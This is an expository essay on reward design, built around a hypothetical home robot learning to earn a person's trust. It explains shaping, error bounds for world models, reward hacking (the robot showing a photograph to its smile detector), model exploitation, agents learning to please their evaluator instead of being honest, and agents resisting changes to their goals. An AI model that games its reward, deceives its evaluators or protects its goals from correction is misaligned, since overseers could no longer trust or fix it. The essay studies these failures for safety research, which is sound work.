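The robot gets a shaping reward of 1.8 as soon as it earns her trust, an early sign that it is on a promising route, but the later shaping rewards cancel this out. The return for the whole trip is $0.9^3$, or 0.729, with or without shaping. If the robot earns her trust and loses it on the next step, the shaping rewards come to $1.8 + 0.9 \times (-2) = 0$. If the makers had instead given it 2 each time it won her trust, with no penalty for losing it, the robot could have repeated the cycle indefinitely for a return of about 10.5. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards its goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

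A good potential makes learning faster. For agents that store their values in a table, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting each value estimate at $\phi(s)$ instead of 0. If the potential equalled the true values, every step of the best route would give a shaped reward of 0, and every mistake would immediately give a negative one. With neural networks the equivalence is less exact. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding the same constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

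The makers could use their trust classifier as the potential, even if they keep training it. The terms still cancel if the robot calculates each potential with the classifier as it was when the robot left one state and when it arrived in the next. They no longer cancel if an agent learning from stored experience recalculates the arrival potential with the current classifier but keeps the old value for the departure.

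Shaping is safe because it cannot make trust worth more than it already was. With the one-step service hatch, going from the hall to the dock is worth 0.9, compared with 0.729 for gaining Ana's trust first, so the best policy is to ignore her, whatever potential the makers assign to her trust. Shaping can help the robot learn faster to gain trust as a means to charging, but to make the robot seek trust for its own sake, the makers have to change which policy is best.

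The makers can do this with a plain reward of $w$ for each step that ends with Ana trusting the robot. On the route through the unlocked room, the robot collects it three times, for a return of $0.729 + 2.71w$. This exceeds the 0.9 from the hatch if $w$ is more than about 0.063. But the robot could earn her trust and then stand in the hall forever, for a return of $w/(1-0.9) = 10w$. If $w$ is more than 0.1, standing in the hall has the higher return and the robot never charges. The range of suitable rewards is narrow even in this simple example, where the makers have a perfect $g$ and the battery never runs out.

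The makers could also change the best policy if they forgot to set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode. Finishing with Ana's trust would then give the robot an extra $0.9^4 \times 2$, or about 1.31, and it would prefer her route to the hatch. They might like the result, but shaping would no longer be guaranteed to leave the task unchanged.

Curiosity bonuses normally lack this guarantee because no later step subtracts the bonus. A robot rewarded for prediction error earns an average of 0.5 each time it presses the switch of the faulty lamp. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the switch forever gives a return of 5, which is more than the robot can ever get from the dock. Keller and colleagues avoided the conflict by training separate policies for exploration and for the task, but an agent with a single policy needs some other correction.

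Bahrpeyma describes several corrections for the bonus. One subtracts each bonus later in the same episode, adjusted for discounting. If the robot earns 0.5 for a press, the correction subtracts $0.5/0.9^2$, or about 0.62, two steps later, so the bonus adds nothing to the robot's overall return. Another uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus, so that actions that are worse for the task remain worse once the bonus is included. This correction also works when the total bonus depends on the agent's actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that demands long exploration, it kept the benefit of curiosity where earlier corrections had lost it. It assumes that the agent eventually settles on a stable policy.

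### Three ways to ground concepts of emotion

So the makers still need $g$ to reward trust for its own sake. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that he doesn't know how to make an advanced AI pursue something complicated that people can describe only in words, such as what they would want if they knew more. He has ideas for simpler targets, including concrete concepts, things with an immediate test of success, and people's feelings. Trust is partly a feeling, so a concept of emotion that the reward function can read would be a start. He considers three ways to get such a concept.

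Byrnes guesses that having engineers build the concepts by hand is "kinda incoherent". A list of emotions is useless until each entry is connected to the sights, sounds and situations that go with it, and the system has to learn those connections. GX-Chen and colleagues could write their mapping by hand because a potion in a game is either in the inventory or not, but nobody could write a similar rule for whether Ana is disappointed.

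Another approach is to imitate biology. The AI would have something like human emotions, which its fixed circuitry could detect directly. The AI would learn a model of its own emotions, using those signals as labels, and the reward function could then recognize the same concepts when the AI applied them to someone else. The robot has no such emotions, and its charging signal and smile detector provide very little information about what it is like to trust someone, so its makers would first have to design emotions for it.

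Byrnes currently leans towards interpretability, which means examining a trained network to find out what its parts represent. The AI would watch many videos of people and form concepts of emotion because they help it predict what people do. Programmers would then find those concepts inside the model and label them. This is the latent classifier described earlier, applied to an emotion instead of an open drawer. He thinks all three approaches would benefit from a detailed, explicit model of human emotions and moods, but nobody has one, and he doesn't expect to get one soon.

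The labels also have to stay correct while the AI keeps learning. Suppose the programmers label the robot's concept of trust and never update the label. After a year with Ana, the robot may have replaced that concept with several finer ones, such as trust with the plants, with her keys and with her secrets. The old label might then cover only one of these, or something that no longer means much. If the programmers keep updating the label, they need a steady supply of correct answers, and eventually the robot will meet or create situations where those answers no longer match what the programmers meant. If Byrnes had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, partly because people already live that way.

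## Errors in the learned model and the learned reward

When the robot practises in imagination, a world model predicts what Ana will do and a learned predictor supplies the reward. Both are sometimes wrong. Random errors do limited damage, but errors that the robot can learn to seek out during training do much more.

### How errors add up

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive an upper limit on the damage for any fixed policy. If $J$ is the return that the policy earns in reality and $\hat J$ is the return it earns in imagination, then

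$$|J-\hat J| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{m L_r}{1-m L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right), \qquad m=\gamma(1+L_\pi)$$

On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the reward predictor's largest error over all states and actions, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest distance between the world model's predicted next state and the real one. A one-unit change in the current state or action can change the next state by at most $L_f$ and the reward by at most $L_r$. A one-unit change in the state can change the policy's action by at most $L_\pi$. The number $m$ combines a one-unit state error with the change in action it can cause, discounted by one step. The bound holds only if $m L_f$ is below 1, so that the discounted effect of a small error fades over time.

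Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.5$, and $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are both 1, which makes $m = 1.8$. The reward error is multiplied by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, because the same mistake can recur on every step. The dynamics error is multiplied by $1.8/(0.1 \times 0.1) = 180$, because a wrong state leads to a wrong action, which adds a new error to the next state. An error of 0.01 could shift the return by 0.1 if it is in the reward and by 1.8 if it is in the dynamics. The dynamics multiplier is very sensitive to $L_f$. It falls to about 64 if $L_f$ is 0.4, and at 0.56 the condition fails and there is no bound.

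Trust may be a difficult case. If Ana found a false entry in the robot's shopping records, the state of the flat would change only slightly, but her behaviour could change for months. If the latent states with and without this discovery were close together, $L_f$ would be large and the bound might not apply.

The multipliers describe the worst case and are poor predictors of the actual gap. When Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 simulated configurations, it held in every one, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap. In a few configurations, the gap was within a fraction of a per cent of the bound. In a separate synthetic test, ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89 per cent but the dynamics error by only about 22 per cent, probably because a reward is a single number and a state consists of many. With equal amounts of data, that would favour spending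 effort on the world model, but the robot's cameras record a new state every moment, while good evidence of Ana's trust might arrive once a week.

Timor and colleagues also distinguish random errors in the reward from systematic ones. They study REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Suppose the robot's trust predictor is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low at random on each step. The errors then cancel on average, and using more rollouts reduces the scatter they cause. If the predictor is instead 0.2 too high whenever Ana is merely being polite, more rollouts only make training push more consistently towards politeness. (A predictor that was always 0.2 too high would do no harm in episodes of fixed length, since every policy would gain the same amount.)

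This result requires fresh noise on every step, but a trained network gives the same output whenever it receives the same latent state. Even if the network's errors came from random labelling mistakes, they act as a bias until someone retrains it.

### When training seeks out the errors

The bound covers every policy that meets its conditions, however the agent chose it, but the actual gap is usually far smaller. Training can widen the gap because it selects policies that score well in imagination, and a policy can score well by exploiting errors in the learned model or reward. Suppose the robot compares 25 plans, each worth 0.5, and estimates each value with a random error of standard deviation 0.1. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.70 on average, although the plan is still worth 0.5.

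This already happens in robotics. In *DexWAC* (2026), a system for dexterous robot hands, practice in imagination raised average success from 65.50 to 67.75 per cent after 500 updates. But the world model had learned from only 50 recorded attempts per task, and with longer training the policy or critic could start to favour physically impossible outcomes. The problem was worst when the system generated several proposals and picked the one the critic scored highest. *WoVR* (2026) describes the same risk in models that generate video, where a rollout that looks plausible but is impossible can end in a false signal of success. One remedy, used in *HaWMPO* (2026), is to penalize the parts of a rollout where the model hallucinates most.

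The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that a visually convincing simulator can still rank policies wrongly. It recommends checking whether the simulator's ranking matches the one from tests on the real robot.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds a definition on this idea of order. Let $T$ be the real dynamics and $\hat T$ the world model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

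$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

Suppose the robot has broken only two promises to Ana, both in a week when she was in an unusually good mood. Its model predicts that she will forgive anything, and estimates the value of keeping promises at 0.8 and breaking them at 0.9. The first estimate is correct, but the true value of breaking promises is 0.3. If the robot breaks promises because of this error, that is model exploitation, even if the reward function is perfect.

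The paper's definition of reward hacking, taken from Skalse and colleagues, has the same form, except that the dynamics stay fixed and the two rankings come from different reward functions. Suppose the robot discovers that a photograph of Ana smiling triggers its smile detector. With $\gamma = 0.9$, holding up the photograph forever gives a discounted return of 10, while making her a cup of tea for one real smile gives about 0.66. The robot's makers, who wanted Ana to be happy, would rank these two policies in the opposite order. The world model makes no errors in this example and correctly predicts the detector's output.

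### Why some exploitation is almost unavoidable

The paper proves that if an agent can choose some policy and every slight variation on it, there is an exploitable pair of policies, meaning two that the world model ranks in the opposite order from reality. The only exceptions are when the model or reality gives every policy the same return, or when both rank all policies identically.

The proof considers small changes to the probabilities with which the robot picks its actions. If some change raises the imagined return and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it are an exploitable pair. If no such change exists at any policy, the two returns always rise and fall together, so the policies have the same order under both. The proof must then extend this local argument to the whole set of policies, which is possible because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities.

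The result still holds if the robot considers only nearly optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones. It also applies to reward functions, since they too produce rankings. With a finite list of policies, there is always some imperfect reward function that cannot be hacked, except in a degenerate case, but there is no such guarantee for world models.

The theorem sets no minimum size for the disagreement, however, and the robot might exploit its model for a gain of a millionth. The paper therefore adds a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and counts a reversal only if both the model and reality prefer their own favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible as long as the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, does not exceed a safe horizon $H$. This is the larger of the two solutions of

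$$(H-1)(H-\varepsilon)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the most by which the model can be wrong about the probability of anything that might happen on the next step.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon is 10 steps and the largest possible return is 10. If the makers tolerate reversals of up to 1, a tenth of that maximum, the model's probabilities may be wrong by up to about 1.2 percentage points. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of 333 steps, so for the same relative tolerance the error must stay below about 0.03 percentage points. Trust takes weeks to build, so a robot that planned for it in one-second steps would need a far more accurate model.

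The formula guarantees safety up to a limit, but a particular model may be safe well past that limit. The formula also assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can fully observe them, whereas the robot has to infer Ana's trust.

### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

An agent can also go wrong when the model and the reward function are both right. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something that merely accompanied reward during training. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the standard example, from Langosco and colleagues. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end.

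If the robot has only ever earned Ana's trust by watering her plants, it may keep watering after she replaces them with plastic ones. The mistake is in what the robot has learned to value. This isn't reward hacking, because the reward function gives the robot nothing for watering plastic plants. The world model may also correctly predict that the water will leave a puddle, so this need not be model exploitation.

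Practice in imagination should eventually correct such a mistake. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes is concerned about plans that an agent could carry out before the correction, such as editing its reward function. He counts refusing an addictive drug as a case of goal misgeneralization. Some people even take a medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding. That is sensible from the person's point of view, but if a machine did the same, its designer could no longer predict what goals it would end up with.

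The terms are not settled, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among terms synonymous with reward hacking or close to it. Separating the two is useful because a better reward function would have kept the robot from the photograph but would not have helped with the plastic plants.

Perfect labels might not help either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. In the robot's training data, "Ana trusts me" and "the annotator will write that Ana trusts me" could be true at exactly the same moments. Training on that data then cannot determine which one the robot learns to value.

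What an agent learns early can also outlast what it learns later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned a single target, and the other 96 then learned a second. The researchers then offered each agent every pair of 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

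Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents kept valuing features of their first target after training on the second, even when the second lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second target's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent preferred. Likewise, a robot that learned to value Ana's cheerful voice before it learned about her trust might keep seeking the voice, and learn less about trust because the voice already accounted for most of the reward. The mazes were very simple, though, and none of the agents had a world model.

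### The updating dilemma

A learned reward can become outdated, or the agent can exploit it (*Controllable AI*, 2026). A common safeguard is to penalize the agent for straying too far from a trusted policy, much as the robot-arm researchers did with their classifiers. The penalty limits how far the agent drifts, but it doesn't update the reward or remove the errors that the agent can exploit.

Trying to prevent one fault tends to worsen the other. For example, the robot can exploit the label for trust if its makers keep updating it, but the label becomes outdated if they freeze it. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

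*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the same choice for the agent's desires in general. Over-sculpting means fitting the desires so closely to the reward function that the agent exploits the function's errors. Under-sculpting means pausing or limiting that fitting, so the agent's desires depend on what it happened to learn first. Over-sculpting typically leads to reward hacking, and under-sculpting to goal misgeneralization. An agent can have both problems at once, so there may be no intermediate amount of sculpting that avoids them.

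Suppose the makers let the trust predictor keep learning, and label each morning by whether Ana hands over her spare keys. On an ordinary morning, she does so 60 per cent of the time if she trusts the robot. When she is late for work, she does so 80 per cent of the time, whether she trusts it or not. With enough mornings, the predictor will output 0.6 for ordinary mornings when she trusts the robot and 0.8 for mornings when she is late. Both outputs correctly predict the label, so further training won't change them. The robot can therefore get more reward by failing to wake her on time than by keeping its promises.

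Correcting the predictor each time the makers spot a trick may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this approach on language models learning counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on the tricks already discovered did not prevent reward hacking, and the reward model's accuracy on test data barely changed (from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent). Adding separate penalties during training, and revising them as new tricks appeared, worked better. But this method can respond to a trick only after the model being trained has begun to use it, so it would offer little protection if the robot's first trick were a serious one.

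A corrected reward may also be safe for only a limited amount of training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards performed nearly optimally in three simulated environments, but in the one for blood glucose monitoring, performance worsened when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that an agent and its evaluator often adapt to each other in ways that make the evaluator's blind spots persist.

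Suppose the makers freeze the predictor after six months. Ana's lateness can no longer gain value from new labels, but the predictor's existing mistakes become permanent. If Ana had a cold during the last few weeks of training, the predictor might keep treating a hoarse voice as a sign of distrust. Byrnes compares such cases to a fear of spiders that persists through thousands of encounters with harmless ones. The predictor's input would also keep changing, because the world model that produces the latent states is still learning.

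### Goals in a changed ontology

An agent's ontology is the things and states that its model of the world contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its ontology. In his example, a machine that has learned classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no well-defined atoms, and the goal would then no longer refer to anything in the model.

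De Blanc's proposal is to translate the new states into the old ones. Let $\phi(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that a new state $s$ corresponds to an old state $s'$. The new state is then worth the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find $\phi$, he also introduces a translation in the other direction. A search adjusts both translations to make the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. This is an approximate form of bisimulation, applied between two models instead of within one.

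He tried the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its model has four cells, but it then discovers that the corridor has five. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. As hoped, the goal therefore became the right-hand end of the longer corridor. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have been worth about half as much as the new second cell.

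The same approach might help the robot after it splits its concept of trust into trust with plants, keys and secrets. But the translation preserves what the old concept predicted, which may differ from what the makers intended. If the old concept mostly predicted whether Ana would hand over her keys, a state in which she trusts the robot with her keys but not her secrets could inherit nearly all of the old concept's value. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes impractical when there are many.

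An agent whose goal refers only to its own inputs, like the robot with the photograph, would avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this option because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may seek to manipulate the signal.

Even a good translation can leave hard cases. Suppose Ana no longer checks any of the robot's work. This could mean that she relies on the robot, which is part of trust, or that she has given up on it. A person would think the case over and notice how they felt about it. Byrnes argues that concepts such as "human flourishing" seem sturdier than they are because people consult their own moral reactions when they apply them. An agent without those reactions might settle the case almost at random, or it might form new concepts that start with no value, and so become indifferent.

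People disagree about how bad this would be. Byrnes tends to expect blatant failures, although he admits he has no crisp argument for this. Others expect a gradual decline, or a future that is merely less good than it could have been. A reader commenting on his essay objects that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing and later training.

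### Partial remedies

An agent's makers could let it learn from only some experiences. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that tests an experience before the agent learns from it if the reward differs enough from what the agent's reward model predicted. The method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both with the agent's current estimate of return. It keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

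Suppose the robot happens to pass the photograph and its smile detector reads 1. A copy of the robot that learns from this experience will hold up the photograph all day, while a copy that doesn't will make tea. If the robot's current reward model assigns no reward to photographs, the first copy scores 0 and the second about 0.66, so the robot discards the experience.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with leaving it out. The bound is $2\varepsilon$ because the estimate might be $\varepsilon$ too high for the copy that learns from the experience and $\varepsilon$ too low for the copy that doesn't. Across four grid worlds and three tasks with simulated bodies, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary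 agents learned to hack the reward. In the simulated-body tasks, a policy frozen after its initial training did much worse, which is evidence against stopping all learning.

The method needs initial experience that contains no hacks. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this experience in versions without the loophole, and they mostly scored the copies using the true dynamics. The gate can also prevent the robot from correcting mistakes. Suppose Ana frowns at the puddle under her plastic plants. A copy that learned from this would water less, but an estimate that still values watering would give that copy a lower score, so the robot would discard the experience that could have corrected it.

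Another option is to freeze only part of what the agent has learned. Byrnes once proposed finding a concept such as human flourishing inside an AI, giving it a very high value, and letting other desires change as long as none could rival it. He has since grown more pessimistic about this, mainly because the concept itself keeps changing. The robot's makers could fix the size of the reward for trust and let the robot keep learning what counts as trust. But the dilemma remains for the part that is still learning, which a label like the spare keys can still mislead.

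An agent may also try to keep its desires from changing. Byrnes gives the example of a man leading a long disarmament project who refuses a drug that would leave him content with the world as it is. An agent that plans far ahead has a similar reason to avoid changes to its goals. This resistance to change would be welcome if the robot had learned to value Ana's trust, but a serious problem if it had learned to value wet plant pots.

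A reader's comment on *Reward Function Design* suggests treating the reward signal as evidence about what is valuable, instead of as the thing to maximize. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old letters. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that Ana would be glad, worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance that she would be heartbroken, worth $-3$. Throwing the letters out now is worth $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ on average, and a robot that took its predictor's average as final would have no reason to ask her. If the robot can instead take one step to ask her first, and leave the box alone if she objects, the plan is worth $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

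This gives the robot a reason to be careful with anything it cannot undo. But it would need to know how strongly a smile, a set of keys or an answer from Ana indicates what she really wants. If it learned this from the same imperfect labels, it could become confident in a wrong conclusion and stop asking her.

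## Rewards based on others' actions and payoffs

The robot can observe Ana's actions much more easily than her feelings. It can see whether she comes into the kitchen, and if they played a game for points, it could see her score. Researchers who train several agents in the same world have built social rewards from this kind of evidence, so their agents don't need to estimate anyone's feelings. Some of these rewards depend on other agents' actions, and some depend on their payoffs, meaning the rewards those agents receive.

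### Influence over what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. Agent $k$ works out how likely agent $j$ is to take each action given what $k$ has just done, and compares this with the average over everything $k$ might have done instead:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s)\,\big]$$

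Here $a_k$ and $a_j$ are the actions of agents $k$ and $j$, and $s$ is the situation. The divergence $D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q]$ is the sum of $p \log (p/q)$ over $j$'s possible actions, and is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Agent $k$'s full reward is a weighted sum of $c_k$ and the reward from the game.

Suppose the robot calls Ana to dinner on half of all evenings and stays silent on the others. She comes into the kitchen 90 per cent of the time when it calls and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't, so she comes on 50 per cent of evenings overall. The reward for calling is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.53 bits. The reward for staying silent is the same, because silence keeps her away just as reliably as a call brings her in.

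If the robot smashed a plate instead of calling, and Ana came running equally often, it would also earn 0.53 bits, because the formula depends on the probabilities of her actions and not on whether she likes the result. If it smashed a plate on only one evening in ten, it would earn 1.79 bits each time, because her arrival would be a bigger departure from her habits, but its average over all evenings would drop to 0.21 bits. The robot earns the highest average reward by smashing plates half the time.

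Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games for five agents. Both are social dilemmas, in which each agent can gain by being selfish, although all of them do better if they cooperate. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so picking too many can permanently stop regrowth in an area. Each apple gives a reward of 1. An agent can also fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

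Ordinary agents reached a collective reward of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest. The basic influence reward raised these to 190 and 1,073, but an agent needed access to the other agents' policies to calculate it. In a more realistic version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and received the reward only for influencing agents it could see. That version scored 392 and 588. Jaques and colleagues report beating the previous best results of 275 and 750, although no single version beat both.

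One influencer in Cleanup learned to move only when going after an apple, so the other agents could tell from its movements whether apples had grown outside their view. A third version of the reward, which scored 166 and 951, applied only to influence through a separate message channel. This is safer because the listener trains its actions on its own game reward and has no reason to respond to messages that don't help it. Across 100 training runs in each game, agents that were more open to influence earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But Jaques and colleagues point out that this benefit may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, since a liar loses its influence only if the listener has time to stop listening.

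Jaques and colleagues also built a small world in which one agent is trapped in a box. A second agent can let it out or eat apples, which never run out. An agent without the influence reward never opened the box once it had finished learning, while an agent with the reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs. Opening the box helps the trapped agent, but shutting a free agent in a box could change its behaviour just as much and earn just as high a reward. They acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on how the designer weights the two rewards.

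### Empowerment in a group

Single-agent empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its own future state, also has a social form. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as interference. If the agent cares about a single quantity, such as the angle of a joint, their formula reduces to

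$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise} + \text{interference}}\right)$$

The signal is how much the agent itself can vary that quantity. With a signal of 3, noise of 1 and no interference, empowerment is 1 bit. Interference of 2 from another agent halves it. Each agent plans its best signal against the interference from the others, and the calculation repeats until none can gain by changing its plan. The method requires a model of how all the agents' actions affect the shared world, but no access to their rewards.

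An egoistic agent picks actions that increase its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent picks actions that increase a chosen partner's. Shah and colleagues tested both using two motorized pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic cord. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the other down through the cord. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright. When the right-hand pendulum was altruistic, the left-hand one got upright in many more cases, including some where its motor was too weak to do this under egoistic control.

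In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the usual rule of aligning with neighbours soon made the whole flock head the same way, and average empowerment fell. Egoistic agents kept their empowerment high by splitting into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another run, 99 agents worked to empower a single leader. They aligned with one another, giving up their own freedom of direction, while the leader moved against the flow.

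Altruistic empowerment partly avoids the plate-smashing problem, because it would reward a robot for unlocking doors for Ana and keeping out of her way. However, it measures how many outcomes she can bring about, not which ones she wants. If she asked the robot to hide the biscuits until the weekend, hiding them would reduce her options, so the reward would penalize the robot for doing what she asked.

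### Wanting to be understood

One-way influence can be unsociable, as the plates show, so a designer might reward mutual influence. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) of Google DeepMind asked which internal rewards would make two agents prefer each other's company when the task gives no reward. They simulated the perceptual crossing experiment, which psychologists designed for people.

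Two agents on a circle can move left, move right or stay still. An agent feels the same buzz whenever it crosses the other agent, a fixed object, or the other agent's "shadow", which follows that agent at a constant distance. When the agents cross each other, both feel the buzz, but an agent whose shadow is crossed feels nothing and cannot respond. People in this experiment spend most of their time with each other. Fernando and colleagues wanted a reward that would produce the same preference without telling the agent which buzzes came from its partner.

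Their curiosity reward uses a small network that predicts whether the next step will bring a buzz. If its confidence is $p$, the agent earns $1-p$ when the prediction is right and $p^n$ when it is wrong, where $n$ is a fixed power. Confident mistakes therefore pay best. The researchers compared this with three rewards for reciprocal understanding:

- The imitation reward compares the first and second halves of the last ten steps. The agent earns it by repeating a pattern of buzzes it felt while still, or by making a pattern and then feeling the same one come back.
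- The influence and impressionability reward asks only that the two patterns be related, not identical. It pays for a recent rise in the mutual information between what the agent does and what it then feels, and between what it feels and what it then does.
- The anticipation test uses the same reward but delays every action by two steps, so that an agent can respond in time only by predicting its partner.

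The agents showed no overall preference for each other when rewarded for curiosity alone, but they did in each of the other three conditions. Fernando and colleagues explain that something will always be unpredictable to a limited predictor, so a curious agent can get its reward from a fixed object, whereas only a partner can return a pattern. Their curiosity reward is closer to raw prediction error than to disagreement between models, so other forms of curiosity could still be a social motive. But the experiment weakens the idea that agents will seek out people merely because people are hard to predict.

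When the researchers removed the impressionability half of the intrinsic reward, which rewards an agent for being influenced, the agents met just as often and took turns influencing each other. The researchers then gave one agent a private signal indicating half of the circle, and an external reward whenever its partner was in that half. The partner received no external reward. Without the intrinsic reward the partner did not cooperate, but with it the first agent learned to guide the partner to the correct half by offering interaction there. This worked less well when the intrinsic reward for both agents was only for influencing the other.

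These rewards use only the agent's own record of what it did and sensed, so they are easy to compute. But the designers had to choose by hand which patterns count, and the agents learned to deal with one particular partner. An agent rewarded for reciprocity would also be rewarded for a quarrel. If Ana snapped at the robot every time it beeped, and it beeped every time she snapped, each could predict the other very well.

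### Adding another's payoff to one's own

A more direct way to make an agent care about others' outcomes is to add their payoffs to its reward. Unlike a sympathy reward, which depends on an estimate of how another agent feels, this reward uses payoffs given by the game.

Suppose Ana and the robot each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to do their share of the housework. If both work, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both skip it, each gets 1. If only one works, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which working means cooperating and skipping means defecting. Each player gets a higher payoff by skipping, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both work than that both skip.

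Now let the robot's reward be its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times Ana's.

| | Robot works | Robot skips | Robot prefers to work if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana works | $3 + 3\lambda$ | $5$ | $\lambda > 2/3$ |
| Ana skips | $5\lambda$ | $1 + \lambda$ | $\lambda > 1/4$ |

The robot will work at a lower level of concern for Ana if she skips than if she works. If she skips, working lowers the robot's payoff by 1 and raises hers by 4. If she works, it lowers the robot's payoff by 2 and raises hers by only 3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the robot would therefore do all the housework when Ana skips and none when she works. If the robot expects her to work with probability $q$, it works when $\lambda > (1+q)/(4-q)$, or about 0.43 when $q$ is a half.

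This assumes that the robot knows Ana's payoffs. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, so that the robot counts her payoff as much as its own, but it believes her payoffs are half their true size. If she works, the robot values working at $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$ and skipping at 5, so it skips. It would need $\lambda$ above 4/3 to work. Overestimating her payoffs lowers this threshold, but adding the same amount to all of them has no effect, since only the differences between them matter.

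A mistake about which outcome Ana prefers is worse. For example, she might politely say she doesn't mind doing the housework alone, and the robot might take her payoff for doing so to be 4 instead of 0. If she works, the robot then values skipping at $5 + 4\lambda$ and working at $3 + 3\lambda$. It skips however much weight $\lambda$ it gives her payoff, and the gap of $2 + \lambda$ grows with that weight.

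Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated agents of this kind in the same game, played for 100 rounds. In active inference, an agent picks actions to minimize a quantity called expected free energy. In this game, that means maximizing expected payoff plus, in some versions, a bonus for learning about the partner. The agent gives weight $1-w$ to its own payoff and $w$ to its partner's, so $\lambda = w/(1-w)$ and the two thresholds in the table become $w = 0.4$ and $w = 0.2$.

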